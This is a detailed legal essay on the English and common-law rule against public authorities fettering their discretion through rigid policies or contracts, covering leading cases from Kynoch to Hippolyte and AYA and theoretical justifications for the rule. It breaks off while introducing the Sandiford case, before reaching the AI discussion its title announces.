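# The rule against fettering discretion: when public authorities may bind their future judgment, and what the rule implies for AI agents

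## Discretion, and the two ways an authority can tie its own hands

The rule against fettering discretion, which English courts also call the non-fettering principle, belongs to the common law, the judge-made law that grew up in England and that many countries once under British rule still share. Under the rule, a public authority that holds a discretion may not bind itself in advance so that it can no longer use the discretion on the facts as they then stand. The two main ways an authority can bind itself are by applying a policy without exception and by signing a contract that dictates how it will use its power in future.

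Public authorities include ministers and their departments, local councils, health bodies, police chiefs and many agencies. They decide who may trade in the street, who gets a council house and who becomes a citizen.

### Powers, duties and the courts

A discretion is a legal power that its holder may use in more than one way, or not use at all. *Making good decisions* (2021), Law Wales' official guide for public bodies in Wales, gives the typical wording of such a power: on receipt of an application, a local authority "may" grant a licence. A council that licenses street traders under this wording can consider how crowded the street already is and whether the applicant has a record of selling bad food, then grant or refuse the licence. If the legislation used "must" instead of "may", the council would have a duty to license any trader who met the conditions.

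The contrast is a little less clear in practice. Law Wales warns that a court could read a limit into the word "may" and require the council to license an applicant who meets every condition in the legislation.

An authority has only the powers that the law gives it. When it exceeds them, it acts ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". It does this when no law covers its action, or when it uses a real power for the wrong purpose. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the British Government Legal Department's handbook for civil servants, gives the example of Blackpool council, which had a statutory power to dispose of its land in any manner it wished. In 2012 the council refused to consider a new office tenancy for a solicitor because her firm had brought claims against it for clients who had tripped. A judge quashed the refusal because Parliament had not given councils control of their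 land so that they could punish people for suing them.

Blackpool used its discretion wrongly, whereas an authority that fetters its discretion commits the odder fault of leaving itself none to use.

A person can challenge either fault through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. In England and Wales, a person with a sufficient interest in the decision must apply to the High Court promptly, and in any event within three months. The judges cannot interfere merely because they think the council was foolish to refuse the licence. If they find the refusal unlawful, they usually quash it, so that the law treats it as never made, and send the application back to the council to decide again. The council may then refuse it lawfully, so a trader can win in court and still not get a licence. Law Wales notes that the court must also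 normally withhold a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error.

Most powers of British government are statutory, meaning that an Act of the legislature confers them. A small remainder are prerogative powers, which the Crown holds at common law and ministers now use on its behalf. I-CONnect's *Fetters on Prerogative Powers*, a post on a constitutional law blog, describes a case in which the UK Supreme Court held that ministers may fetter prerogative powers absolutely, but not statutory ones.

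### A policy without exceptions, a contract about the future

Suppose the council receives hundreds of applications a year and adopts a policy of normally refusing licences within a hundred metres of a school. The council may do this. As Law Wales explains, policies make decisions more consistent and easier to predict, and an authority with many applications could hardly manage without one. But the council would be at fault if it refused to hear why a particular trader's case is different. Law Wales gives real examples of rules too rigid to be lawful, including rules that no serving officer of a police force may ever become its chief constable and that the police will never prosecute a given type of offence.

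An authority can fetter its discretion even under a policy that has exceptions written into it, as the High Court case *Hiri v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014) shows. The claimant, a soldier from Botswana serving in the British Army, could become a citizen only if the Home Secretary was satisfied of his "good character". In 2011 a traffic camera recorded him driving at 81 miles an hour on a motorway with a temporary limit of 50, and a court fined him £100. Home Office guidance told officials that they should not normally disregard a conviction for "excessive speeding". They refused his application and confirmed the refusal twice, although his commanding officer had written that his record was exemplary. The last official searched for an earlier applicant with a similar conviction who had succeeded, found none, and took that as a reason to refuse.

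Mrs Justice Lang accepted that the Home Secretary could have a policy on convictions. What she faulted was the mechanical way in which officials had applied it, since the Act called for an assessment of the whole person, "not just ticking boxes on a form". An applicant was entitled to a decision on his own merits even if his case was unique. Yet she also rejected the argument that the refusal was irrational. The Home Secretary had to reconsider, and the judgment did not oblige her to say yes. (Strictly, the good-character test asks for an assessment, and the free choice comes only after an applicant passes it. The judge applied the rule against fettering to the assessment all the same.)

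The contract branch of the rule involves a second party. The council might promise the owner of a shopping centre that it will license no traders on the street outside for ten years. In the fourth year, half the shops stand empty, residents want a market, and a trader applies. The Act allows the council to grant the licence, but the council has already promised to refuse it. Crown Law's *Recent consideration of the fettering doctrine*, a note by the Queensland government's lawyers, cites the 1977 Australian case *Ansett* for the principle that a public authority cannot by contract disable itself from performing a statutory duty, or bind itself to use a statutory discretion in a particular way in future. In England, Lord Birkenhead had already called it a well-established principle in 1926 that bodies with powers for public purposes cannot divest themselves of those powers, according to the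 case summary of *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co. Ltd v The Corporation of Southport*.

The rule must leave room for ordinary contracts. Councils buy vehicles and hire cleaners, and each purchase leaves them less money to spend on other things. It is harder to say how much a contract may restrict an authority than how firmly an authority may hold to a policy, partly because an authority can drop a policy when it likes, while a contract gives somebody else a claim. In policy cases, the person invoking the rule is usually a disappointed applicant who complains that the authority would not change its mind, whereas in contract cases the authority itself often invokes the rule to escape a bargain it regrets.

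An authority may take orders from another body, or pass a decision to someone else when the legislation does not allow it. Both faults look similar to fettering from outside, but in both the wrong person decides, whereas an authority that fetters itself is the right decision-maker and has decided too soon.

### "Now for then"

Later judges turn to a case about two boys convicted of murder for a full statement of the rule. In November 1993 a jury convicted Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, both then eleven, of murdering two-year-old James Bulger. The law prescribed a sentence with no fixed end, detention "during Her Majesty's pleasure". The Home Secretary then set their tariff, the minimum period they would have to serve for punishment and deterrence, at fifteen years. The trial judge had recommended eight years and the Lord Chief Justice ten.

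Both boys sought judicial review. In the first court, Lord Justice Pill objected mainly to fixing a tariff at the outset, and less to its length, because children can change greatly while a tariff runs. Two of the three Court of Appeal judges disagreed, reading a 1991 Act as allowing a penal term that the child must serve, but the Home Secretary's appeal still failed. The House of Lords finally held in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte T* (1997), usually cited as *ex parte Venables* [1998], that a policy of setting an inflexible tariff for a child was unlawful (O'Hanlon, 1997, *Tariff element in sentences on child murderers wrong*).

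Lord Browne-Wilkinson, one of the five judges, reasoned that when Parliament gives someone a discretion to use from time to time over a period, the holder must use it on each occasion in the light of the circumstances at that time. The holder therefore cannot commit himself now to what he will do later. "He cannot exercise the power nunc pro tunc", the judge wrote. He also cannot decide now to ignore a factor that may turn out to be relevant.

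The Latin means "now for then". Lawyers ordinarily use it for backdating, as when a court makes an order today that takes effect from an earlier date. Lord Browne-Wilkinson applied it instead to decisions made in advance. A Home Secretary who decides in 1994 that a child must stay in custody into his twenties is making a decision that belongs to later years, without knowing what the child will have become.

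The same passage allows the holder of a power to develop a policy for most cases, but the policy must not stop him from departing from it or from considering what is relevant in the case before him. If it does, both the policy and the decisions he takes under it are unlawful.

This reasoning depends largely on the premise that the authority can use the power from time to time. Crown Law notes that some discretions can be used only once. Even with a continuing power, an authority can make a decision today that has effects later. A council that grants a three-year licence has less freedom for three years, but it has used its power on the facts of the day, not fettered it. Using a power can be hard to distinguish from promising how to use it, especially where contracts are concerned.

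Leaving a power unused is also different from giving it up. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case of 1995, Parliament had enacted a compensation scheme and left the Home Secretary to choose when it would come into force. According to a summary published by CICAP, the appeals panel for criminal injuries compensation, he had no duty to start the scheme at any particular time. But the House of Lords held, with two judges dissenting, that he had to keep the question under consideration and could not give up the power in a way that prevented him or his successors from using it later. A minister who binds an office also binds its later holders, whom voters may have put there to do something else.

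### The leading cases, and where the rule applies

Two of the leading cases, *Ex parte Kynoch* (1919) and the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), concern policies. The others concern binding undertakings or contracts. They are *Oswald v Ayr Harbour Trustees* (1883), *The Amphitrite* (1921) and the Australian decision in *Searle v Commonwealth* (2019).

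Courts apply the rule in England and Wales, Australia, Canada, Singapore and other common-law systems, though its form varies. In Hong Kong, CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a public legal information page, cites *ex parte Venables* for the point that a court can quash a decision that rests rigidly on a blanket policy. Singapore's judges have drawn heavily on the English cases about policies, but the contract branch is less established there.

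### What the freedom costs

An authority's freedom to respond to new facts also makes its word less reliable. The street trader who buys a van relying on a published policy would like the council to stick to it, and so would the owner of the shopping centre. In *Hiri* the judge quoted a standard textbook, *De Smith's Judicial Review*, which presents the rule as balancing the legitimate values of certainty and consistency with responsiveness to the unusual case. That balance works fairly well for policies, because an applicant can usually plan around a policy that gives way only for good reason.

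The rule is harder to apply to contracts. Seddon (2019), in *Searle v Commonwealth [2019] NSWCA 127*, states the traditional view that freedom to govern overrides freedom of contract, and that a contractor who loses as a result has no remedy. Crown Law identifies two competing considerations: a minister or public authority should remain free to act in the public interest in the circumstances at the time, and government should be able to make contracts that the other party can trust.

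The second of these is a public interest as well as a private one. A firm that knows the council may walk away can raise its price, ask for the money first or decline to bid, and each of these hurts the public too. Seddon reports that the appeal judges in *Searle*, a sailor's claim over a broken training contract, gave weight to the concern that a government is not a credible commercial partner if it does not keep its contracts. A routine contract may also turn out to be a fetter only because of later events that nobody foresaw. If a court then declares it void, both sides can be left unsure of their legal position after years of performance.

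## How a policy becomes an unlawful fetter

The law on rigid policies goes back to a 1919 Court of Appeal case. Kynoch, a company with land beside the Thames, needed permission from the Port of London Authority to build a deep-water wharf there. The authority refused because Parliament had given the authority itself the duty of providing such facilities. Kynoch challenged the refusal, but the court upheld it because the authority had first considered the company's case fully, on its merits and with the public interest in mind.

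Judges still treat *Rex v Port of London Authority Ex parte Kynoch Ltd* as the classic case because of one passage, in which Lord Justice Bankes distinguished two kinds of conduct. In the first, an authority honestly adopts a policy, hears the applicant, and tells him that it will follow the policy and decide against him unless there is something exceptional in his case. Bankes thought that even Kynoch's lawyers would accept this, provided the reasons for the policy were legitimate. In the second, an authority refuses to use its discretion at all by resolving "not to hear any application of a particular character by whomsoever made".

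An applicant may well lose even with a hearing, but the hearing gives him a chance, however small, to show that his case is unusual. Kynoch, for instance, might have argued that its stretch of river needed a wharf that the authority had no plans to build.

### A £25 floor and a £20 cylinder

Half a century later, in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology*, the House of Lords had to decide how far the Bankes passage applied to a government department that paid grants on a large scale.

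Until 1966, British firms were entitled to tax allowances for investment. The Industrial Development Act 1966 replaced the allowances with grants, which the Board of Trade, and later the Minister of Technology, "may" make towards the cost of new machinery or plant. The ordinary rate was 20 per cent, rising to 40 per cent for spending in development areas. The board decided not to pay grants on any single item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen learned of this limit from a letter the board sent in July 1966, a few weeks before the Act came into force.

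The company sold oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen and other gases, many of them in metal cylinders that it collected from customers and refilled. Each cylinder cost about £20, and the company spent over £4 million on them in the three years after the Act came into force. At the 20 per cent rate, a grant would have been worth more than £800,000. The floor ruled out any grant for the cylinders, although the large tanks in which the company stored liquid gas clearly qualified.

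British Oxygen asked the courts to declare that the board could not refuse a grant solely because each cylinder cost less than £25. The company relied on *Kynoch* to argue that the £25 minimum was a rule, and that someone who holds a discretion may not make a rule for himself about how he will use it.

Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges simply agreed, found no guidance in the Act about when the board should pay. Parliament had set out who was eligible and left the rest to the minister, who could therefore adopt a limiting rule if he thought that policy or good administration called for one. The minister had to act in good faith and could not act so unreasonably that he was not genuinely using the discretion.

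Lord Reid also saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He had no objection to that, provided the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It could consider written submissions instead of holding an oral hearing.

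British Oxygen lost on this point because Lord Reid was satisfied that officials, who had corresponded with the company since May 1966, had carefully considered everything it had to say and would continue to do so. He did not ask whether they had ever made an exception to the floor, or how often.

An applicant can have something new to say about the policy as well as about his own case. Lord Reid thought that an authority may sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing the policy, so a firm with ordinary cylinders could still ask the minister to lower the minimum cost for a grant. Presumably officials can deal briefly with a point they have already answered many times.

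Viscount Dilhorne agreed that the company should lose, but he doubted whether the Bankes passage suited this kind of scheme. He thought it rather pointless for the board to consider applications that its policy was bound to reject. Publishing the floor would spare firms the expense of applying, and anyone who disliked it could press for a different policy. He also disliked the company's argument that it deserved different treatment because it bought in bulk, since a large firm could then get grants on cylinders for which a small firm got nothing. The Lords did not have to settle his doubt, because the board had considered British Oxygen's application anyway. Later courts have followed Lord Reid.

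Although the company lost, Lord Reid thought it was entitled to know whether the cylinders were eligible under the Act, because the minister might one day change his mind about the floor. He concluded that they could be, at least in part. The Lords ordered the company to pay only three quarters of the minister's costs.

### Four questions for the court

No statute sets out a test for policies. But judges who apply *Kynoch* and *British Oxygen* have to answer roughly four questions.

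1. Does the authority have a discretion? British Oxygen also wanted grants for its gas tankers, but the Act itself excluded vehicles, so the minister had no choice to make about them and nothing to fetter. The legislation need not spell the power out. A court may infer, for example, that officials who can decide a claim can also reopen it.
2. Is there a policy, and did it settle this application? The policy does not have to be a formal document: the board mentioned its £25 floor in a letter about stand-by equipment. If the policy defeats the purpose of the Act, or if no reasonable authority could have adopted it, the claimant can win on that ground without proving that anyone applied it rigidly.
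3. Did the authority hear the applicant? Someone has to read what the applicant sends and take it in.
4. Could anything the applicant said have changed the result? Officials who read every page and then refuse because they believe the policy leaves them no choice have not used the discretion. A judge cannot look into their minds, so the evidence is usually the reasons they gave and how they treated other people who asked for an exception.

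Authorities seldom refuse outright to read what applicants send them, so the parties in recent cases mostly argue about whether the applicant could have changed the result.

### Wording and practice

The wording of a policy does not by itself settle whether the policy is a fetter. In a housing dispute, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a policy is safe if it includes the word "normally" and a fetter if it mentions no exceptions.

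Planning policy in England had long provided for developers to contribute towards affordable housing. Ministers came to think that these contributions were holding back small builders, and in November 2014 one of them announced in Parliament that councils should not seek contributions on sites of ten homes or fewer. Councils in designated rural areas could choose a lower limit of five. West Berkshire and Reading councils took the government to court, arguing that the announcement amounted to an instruction to depart from their local plans, which by statute are the starting point for planning decisions. The High Court agreed in 2015.

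On appeal in *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government v West Berkshire*, Laws and Treacy (2016) disagreed. They accepted the rule against fettering, but held that a policymaker may state a policy in unqualified terms. They thought it would be "idle, and most likely confusing" to require every policy statement to include a warning about the rule, because the rule binds the official who applies the policy whether or not the text mentions it. They quoted the textbook *De Smith's Judicial Review* for the point that an authority's willingness to consider exceptions is much better evidence of whether it has fettered its discretion than the wording of its policy.

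This helped the government a good deal. On the second day of the High Court hearing, its barrister had explained that local circumstances might still justify a council asking for contributions from a small site. The judge noted that the announcement contained no such qualification. Laws and Treacy thought the barrister had merely described how the law treats any planning policy, and that the judge had confused the policy's content with how councils may lawfully use it.

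They did set limits. A minister may tell councils how much weight he thinks his policy deserves, but he may not lay down the law about it or urge them to act outside the statute. (He makes national planning policy under the prerogative, where the rule against fettering applies differently, but councils decide planning applications under statutory powers.)

The way officials apply a policy can also count against an authority. In *Hiri*, the guidance left room for exceptions, but officials applied it mechanically. A policy that lists exceptions is still rigid if the authority refuses to consider any others.

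### Hippolyte and the residence requirement

The Home Office set up the Windrush Scheme in 2018, after a scandal over its treatment of Commonwealth citizens who had lived lawfully in Britain for decades but could not prove it. The scheme also covers some of their children. Those who came to the UK before they were 18 and have lived there continuously since can get indefinite leave to remain, which is permission to stay with no time limit.

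Jeanell Hippolyte met every condition of the scheme except continuous residence. Her father came to Britain from St Lucia in 1956. She arrived in August 2000, aged 17, and took a course in business administration. In 2002 the Home Office wrote to tell her that her time as a student would give her no claim to stay, and she went home when the course ended. She has lived in the UK continuously only since August 2020. Her two sons were born there, and she has seven brothers and sisters who are British citizens.

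Her lawyers argued that the residence requirement is a stand-in for strong ties to Britain, and that she could show such ties in other ways. Under the Immigration Act 1971, the Home Secretary may allow a person to stay even if they do not qualify under any rule or scheme. In May 2023 the lawyers pressed the Home Secretary to use that power. Officials replied that they had acknowledged and considered the representations, but "discretion was not considered appropriate to apply as mandatory requirements have not been met".

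In *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, officials declined to waive the requirement "as" Hippolyte did not meet it. Singh (2025), giving the Court of Appeal's main judgment in November 2025, read "as" to mean "because". That reason applies to everybody who asks for a waiver, so the officials had failed to use their discretion, rather than using it and deciding against her.

The Home Office also argued that she had used the wrong form. In its guidance on leave outside the Immigration Rules, the code that covers most applications to enter or stay, it asked people to use the form for the route that most closely matched their circumstances. The Home Office said this meant the family life form or, failing that, a general form for indefinite leave. Singh thought she had followed the guidance, because the Windrush form was the closest match. The family route would not have helped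 her, as she fell far short of its conditions.

He then said more broadly that an authority may have a policy on how people should ask for an exception, but that policy must be flexible too. He imagined an authority that accepts only online applications and a person with no computer who writes a letter instead. If officials throw the letter away unread, they fetter their discretion just as they would by refusing to consider the merits. He added that too much insistence on forms encourages officials to ask whether somebody is close to being a family case or a Windrush case, and to lose sight of the person as a whole.

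The guidance also contained a closed list. It described leave outside the rules as being for "compelling compassionate" cases, broadly those in which refusal would have unjustifiably harsh consequences. Singh accepted that the Home Secretary could make such grants rare and did not have to create a parallel system for people who fail to qualify under the rules. But he did not accept that these could be the only reasons for a grant, and in his view there were no factors she could refuse to consider.

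This goes too far if taken literally, because an authority must disregard anything that the law makes irrelevant. Blackpool council broke that rule when it held a solicitor's lawsuits against her. Singh's next sentence makes the more modest claim that the Home Secretary must at least be willing to consider whatever an applicant wishes to say. She can then decide that it carries no weight.

### A power that survived on paper

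In *Hippolyte*, the letters showed that nobody had considered an exception. An authority has a stronger case if it can point to exceptions it has made, as the Home Office tried to do in 2026.

Under a treaty in force since August 2025, the UK can send people who crossed the Channel in small boats back to France, and in exchange it accepts others who apply from there. Some of the people it wants to send back say they are victims of human trafficking. Officials first decide, normally within five working days, whether there are reasonable grounds to believe this. If there are, the person can usually stay for a recovery period of at least 30 days while officials investigate further. Since 2013, people whose claims were rejected at this first stage had been able to ask officials to reconsider, for instance because of a new medical report.

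On 16 September 2025 the High Court halted one man's removal so that he could ask for reconsideration. The next day the Home Secretary amended the official guidance so that anyone she intended to remove to France, or to another country that had signed the European conventions on trafficking and on human rights, lost the right to ask. Officials had also proposed a milder option that would have let people apply from abroad. The Home Office worried that a 30-day window for requests would delay removals, which the treaty requires within a set time, and encourage false claims. About 40 per cent of the people it notified of removal to France had entered the trafficking system.

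Five people challenged the change. The Home Secretary's lawyers replied that officials still had an implied power to reopen any decision and that they used it. On 10 July 2026, Sheldon (2026), in *AYA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, accepted that the power existed, but the Home Office's evidence that officials used it was much weaker. One senior official stated that a specialist would still review requests "to some extent" where this was practical, and that nobody would record the review. After the hearing, another official answered the judge's questions with the results of a file search. Between 17 September 2025 and 6 May 2026, officials had reconsidered 16 decisions despite the new guidance. Each time, they did so after somebody had threatened litigation and because they had found a fundamental error in the original decision, never because new evidence had become available.

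The discretion could therefore help a person with a lawyer and a badly flawed decision, but apparently not someone with only a new medical report. Officials did look again at the case of one claimant, KAG, but they checked the old decision against the old information and ignored the new evidence. Sheldon acknowledged that the Home Secretary had not fettered her discretion entirely, but held that limiting it in this way was still unlawful.

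He drew on Mr Justice Kerr's 2019 ruling on an earlier version of the guidance. Under that version, officials would reconsider a case only if a recognised body, such as an organisation supporting the person, asked them to. The Home Office had been willing to depart from that policy too, but only when directly threatened with litigation. Kerr found the policy rigid because even the strongest case could fail if someone other than a recognised body presented it.

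*AYA* gives more importance to wording than *West Berkshire* does. The new guidance was blunt, and officials sent letters telling people they were not entitled to a reconsideration. Sheldon thought this would have a chilling effect, since people would reasonably conclude that there was no point in asking. The difference probably lies in who reads the policy. A council planner who reads an unqualified ministerial statement knows that planning law still requires him to weigh it against everything else. Someone in a detention centre who reads that no reconsideration is available is likely to believe it and not ask, so officials have no chance to make an exception.

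Before turning to the fetter, Sheldon had held that, without reconsideration, the system for identifying victims was not robust enough to satisfy the Modern Slavery Act 2015. First interviews may take place in the middle of the night, within hours of a sea crossing, and trauma can delay disclosure. He noted that 79 per cent of the reasonable-grounds decisions reconsidered in 2025 ended in the person's favour. Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Secretary acted unlawfully by denying victims of trafficking an effective process*, a summary by barristers who acted for four of the claimants, puts the figure at 77 per cent for decisions at the later, more thorough stage.

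These percentages cover only the cases that officials agreed to reopen, which were presumably the more promising ones, so they do not mean that four refusals in five were wrong. They are still relevant to Viscount Dilhorne's doubt in *British Oxygen* about whether hearing people out is worthwhile. It may well be a waste of time when the policy concerns the price of a gas cylinder and nobody disputes the price, but new evidence can quite often change the answer when officials decide within days whether to believe a frightened person's story.

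### What a successful claimant gets

A claimant who proves that a policy was an unlawful fetter has shown that the authority never properly made the decision. She therefore normally wins a fresh decision, not the grant or leave to remain she applied for.

Hippolyte was at first refused even that. In 2024 the High Court judge, again Sheldon, agreed that officials had failed to consider a waiver, but he refused her any remedy because he thought it highly likely that the error had made no substantial difference to the outcome. Before Parliament introduced that test in 2015, a court could refuse a remedy on this basis only if the authority would inevitably have made the same decision. Judges must now refuse a remedy when the lower standard is met, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it.

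Sheldon reasoned that the Home Secretary would have seen no historic injustice in Hippolyte's case and would have expected her to raise her family circumstances in a separate application. Singh rejected both steps, because the scheme does not require a historic injustice and the separate route was not open to her. Sheldon had also not addressed her central argument, that her ties to Britain brought her within the spirit of the scheme. No witness from the Home Office had given evidence about what officials would have decided, so Sheldon had strayed into what earlier rulings call "forbidden territory", the merits of a decision that is for someone else to make.

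According to Singh, a court should be especially careful when the error is a failure to use a discretion at all. This makes sense because the judge then has little to go on except his own opinion of the case. If the official had weighed nine factors and overlooked a tenth, the judge could see how the official treated the nine and form some idea of how much the tenth would have mattered.

On appeal the Home Office produced internal emails from December 2021. In one, an official could not see how an exception for Hippolyte would be in the spirit of the scheme, given the long periods of her adult life she had spent overseas. This is fairly good evidence of what the department thought at the time, but Singh doubted whether the court should admit the emails so late. He said that in any event they did not persuade him that the same outcome was highly likely, so the bar for withholding a remedy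 is evidently high.

He was equally frank about her prospects. She does not qualify under the scheme, and the Home Secretary may well refuse her again after considering the matter lawfully. Her victory may bring only a better-written refusal, but officials will have to answer her argument about her ties to Britain, which they had never done. It is harder to refuse someone for a stated reason than by just citing a requirement.

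The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) in *AYA* records that the change to the guidance was unlawful, but that most of the decisions in the claimants' individual cases were lawful. Deighton Pierce Glynn's *Court orders that victim of trafficking must be brought back*, a statement by solicitors for a Sudanese claimant known as GIP, reports that the court quashed the amendment later in July. This restored the right to request reconsideration to everyone who had lost it.

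The court gave GIP himself more relief. It ordered the Home Secretary to take all reasonable steps to bring him back from France and declared that there were reasonable grounds to believe he was a victim of trafficking. But besides the fetter, the court had also found that the decisions on his own trafficking claim were fundamentally flawed and that his removal was unlawful. Both sides received permission to appeal on various points, but the orders took effect in the meantime. His solicitors expected the Court of Appeal to hear the case later in 2026.

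## Why rigid policies are forbidden, and which powers escape the ban

An authority that loses a fettering case may give the same answer again, so defenders of the rule have to explain why a second decision is worthwhile. Their explanation also matters in practice, because English courts exempt some powers from the rule, and we need to know what the rule is for to judge whether an exemption makes sense.

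### How a policy can matter without deciding the case

Adam Perry, a legal philosopher, set out a puzzle about lawful policies in *The Flexibility Rule in Administrative Law* (2017). A policy has to affect what officials decide, or it would be pointless. But officials may not let it override the merits of a case, and it is hard to see how it can affect their decisions without doing so.

A lawful policy can change outcomes. The £25 floor in *British Oxygen* affected who got a grant, and the House of Lords upheld it. But it is hard to see how a policy can do this if officials must still decide each case on its merits. Suppose a council normally refuses street-trading licences within a hundred metres of a school, and a trader wants a pitch eighty metres away. If the merits favour refusal, the official would have refused without the policy, and if they favour a licence, she has to grant it despite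 the policy, so the policy seems to make no difference.

Perry's answer starts from the fact that officials are often unsure what the merits require. A strict rule settles every case it covers, whatever the merits, while a rule of thumb stops applying once the official is confident enough that the merits require a different decision. Perry argues that a lawful policy is a rule of thumb, and that it can work in either of two ways. It can break a tie, so that an official who finds the case for granting and the case for refusing equally strong follows the policy. Or it can require her to be more confident before she departs from it.

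Suppose that without a policy the official would grant a licence whenever she thought that was more likely than not the better decision, and that under the policy she needs to be 80 per cent sure. A trader whose case leaves her 60 per cent sure would get a licence only without the policy, while one whose case leaves her 90 per cent sure would get it either way. Officials don't put figures on their confidence, but most people would recognise the difference between leaning towards an exception and being convinced that one is justified.

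Perry's account fits the cases fairly well. When Lord Justice Bankes allowed an authority in *Kynoch* to tell an applicant that he would lose unless there was something exceptional in his case, he in effect let it require more confidence than usual. Perry's account does not settle how much more. An official who needs to be 99.9 per cent sure is in practice applying a strict rule, and a judge would have trouble proving it.

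Counting consistency among the merits probably explains part of how policies work, but it doesn't fully solve the puzzle. If the council refused ten traders near schools last year, licensing an eleventh would be unfair to them, so the policy has changed what the merits require. However, a new policy also affects its first applicant, before the council has refused anyone under it.

### What the legislature intended

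Lawyers most often explain the rule by legislative intent. By writing "may" instead of "must", Parliament showed that it wanted somebody to use judgment, so an authority that decides never to use the power has in effect rewritten the Act. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned this way in the case about the two boys' tariffs, starting from the kind of discretion that Parliament had conferred.

The word "may" gives an authority a choice without specifying how it should choose. Parliament could just as well want a minister to study the whole field once and set a rule. Lord Reid accepted in *British Oxygen* that the minister could adopt a limiting rule, but the conclusion that he also had to listen to requests for exceptions needs further argument.

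American courts have often declined to take that step. In *United States v Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the Supreme Court let the federal communications regulator reject applicants who already owned as many stations as its rules allowed without giving them a full hearing. The statute provided for a hearing before a refusal, but the court relied on the fact that applicants could ask for a waiver. In *Heckler v Campbell* (1983), officials had used tables to decide whether there were jobs for disability claimants of a given age, education, work experience and physical capacity. The court held that officials could settle that general question by rule and did not have to reopen it for each claimant. *Lopez v Davis* (2001) went further. Under the statute, the prisons bureau "may" take up to a year off the sentence of a prisoner convicted of a nonviolent offence who completes drug treatment.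 The bureau excluded everyone whose offence involved a firearm, and the court upheld the exclusion, which an English judge would probably have called a fetter.

A defender can reply that legislators at Westminster write against a different background. English judges have read discretions this way since at least 1919, and a Parliament that dislikes the result can authorise a strict rule in plain words, so it is reasonable to presume that it wants flexibility when it does not mention the matter. I think this is sound, but it relies on a settled habit of interpretation without explaining why judges adopted the habit or why legislators should be content with it. To explain that, a defender has to show that flexible decisions are more accurate or treat people better.

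### Mistakes by rule and mistakes by judgment

The academic lawyers Denis Galligan and Chris Hilson have defended flexibility as a way of avoiding error. Policymakers have to write in general terms and cannot foresee every case, so a policy will restrict some people it should not. If the trader eighty metres from the school works only in August, when the school is shut, an official who is free to listen can make an exception.

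But officials also make mistakes, sometimes by departing from a policy that gave the right result. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a strict policy gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases. A flexible official corrects 30 of those but wrongly departs from the policy in 5 per cent of the other 950, which adds 47 or 48 new mistakes. She makes 67 or 68 errors in total, compared with 50 under the strict policy.

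The official catches most of the policy's mistakes and seldom makes one of her own. But the policy gets 19 cases right for every one it gets wrong, so even a low rate of wrong departures can introduce more errors than she corrects. To break even, she would have to keep her wrong departures to 30 of the 950 cases the policy gets right, or about 3.2 per cent.

Under Perry's rule of thumb, the official needs more confidence before making an exception, so she will miss some deserving cases but make far fewer bad exceptions. Suppose she now corrects only 20 of the 50 and wrongly makes exceptions in 1 per cent of the rest.

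| Approach | Policy's errors left standing | New errors from wrong departures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Flexible official, low bar for exceptions | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Flexible official, high bar for exceptions | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |

The totals also weight all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally bad. With the low bar, flexibility would still be worth having if wrongly following the policy did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly departing from it. The ratio is surely higher in the trafficking cases, because a mistaken refusal to look again can send a victim abroad, while an unnecessary second look takes some staff time and causes a delay. With gas cylinders, either mistake costs somebody money.

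The argument from error supports flexibility in some schemes and strict rules in others, depending on error rates that hardly anyone measures. The rule against fettering does not distinguish between these schemes. A defender of the rule might answer that judges cannot measure error rates either, and that a general requirement of flexibility is simple to apply and right often enough. This is a reasonable argument, but authorities defend strict policies on the same grounds.

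### A say in the decision

Perry justifies the rule on the ground that people affected by a decision should be able to take part in it by arguing about how the authority ought to use its power in their case. Under a strict policy, they can still submit arguments, but those arguments cannot change the outcome. On this view, the authority wrongs them even if the policy gives the right answer.

Judges have come close to adopting this view. In the High Court's *R (Sadat & ors; Farah & ors) v Home Secretary* (2026), a challenge by seven foreign students, Mrs Justice Steyn quoted a 2018 judgment in which Lord Justice Leggatt called the rule "a requirement founded in procedural fairness". He drew a limit from this. An authority must be willing to consider arguments for departing from its policy, but it does not have to "cast around for possible reasons to do so". (There may be an exception for facts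 so striking that it would be irrational to ignore them.)

That limit is hard to explain if the aim is accuracy, because an official who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would search the file for unusual features whether or not the applicant had pointed them out. It makes more sense if the aim is to give the applicant a say, since the official then only has to listen to what the applicant raises.

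Viscount Dilhorne's doubt in *British Oxygen* is an objection to participation as much as to anything else, because inviting people to argue may only waste their time and raise their hopes if the answer will almost certainly be no. A different objection is that people can have their say when the authority makes the policy. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before they adopt it, which partly compensates for the lack of exceptions afterwards. But few people comment on a rule that they do not yet know will affect them, and a comment on a general rule is no substitute for explaining one's own circumstances.

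The right to participate is a weaker explanation for the ban when a policy is too generous. A police force that resolves never to prosecute a certain type of offence fetters its discretion, but the offenders have no wish to contest the policy. Present and future victims do have a grievance, but it is less obvious that each of them has a claim to take part in a decision about somebody else. The more natural complaint is that the police will get some cases badly wrong.

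Probably none of the three justifications accounts for the whole rule. They all lead to the same result in an ordinary licensing case, but they differ when an authority's power does not come from a statute. If the rule rests on what Parliament intended, it should apply only to statutory powers. If it rests on accuracy or participation, the source of the power should make no difference, since a blanket refusal under a prerogative power can be just as mistaken and gives the applicant just as little chance to be heard.

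### A prisoner in Bali

The leading decision on this is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Sandiford) v The Secretary of State* (2014). Lindsay Sandiford, a 57-year-old British woman, was in prison in Bali awaiting execution by firing squad for drug offences. After her arrest in May 2012 she helped the police, who then arrested four other people, all of whom were convicted. The Foreign Secretary's policy was to give consular help to Britons facing execution abroad but not to pay for their lawyers, and it made no exceptions. The UKSC Blog records that officials put her in touch with a local lawyer willing to work for expenses only.

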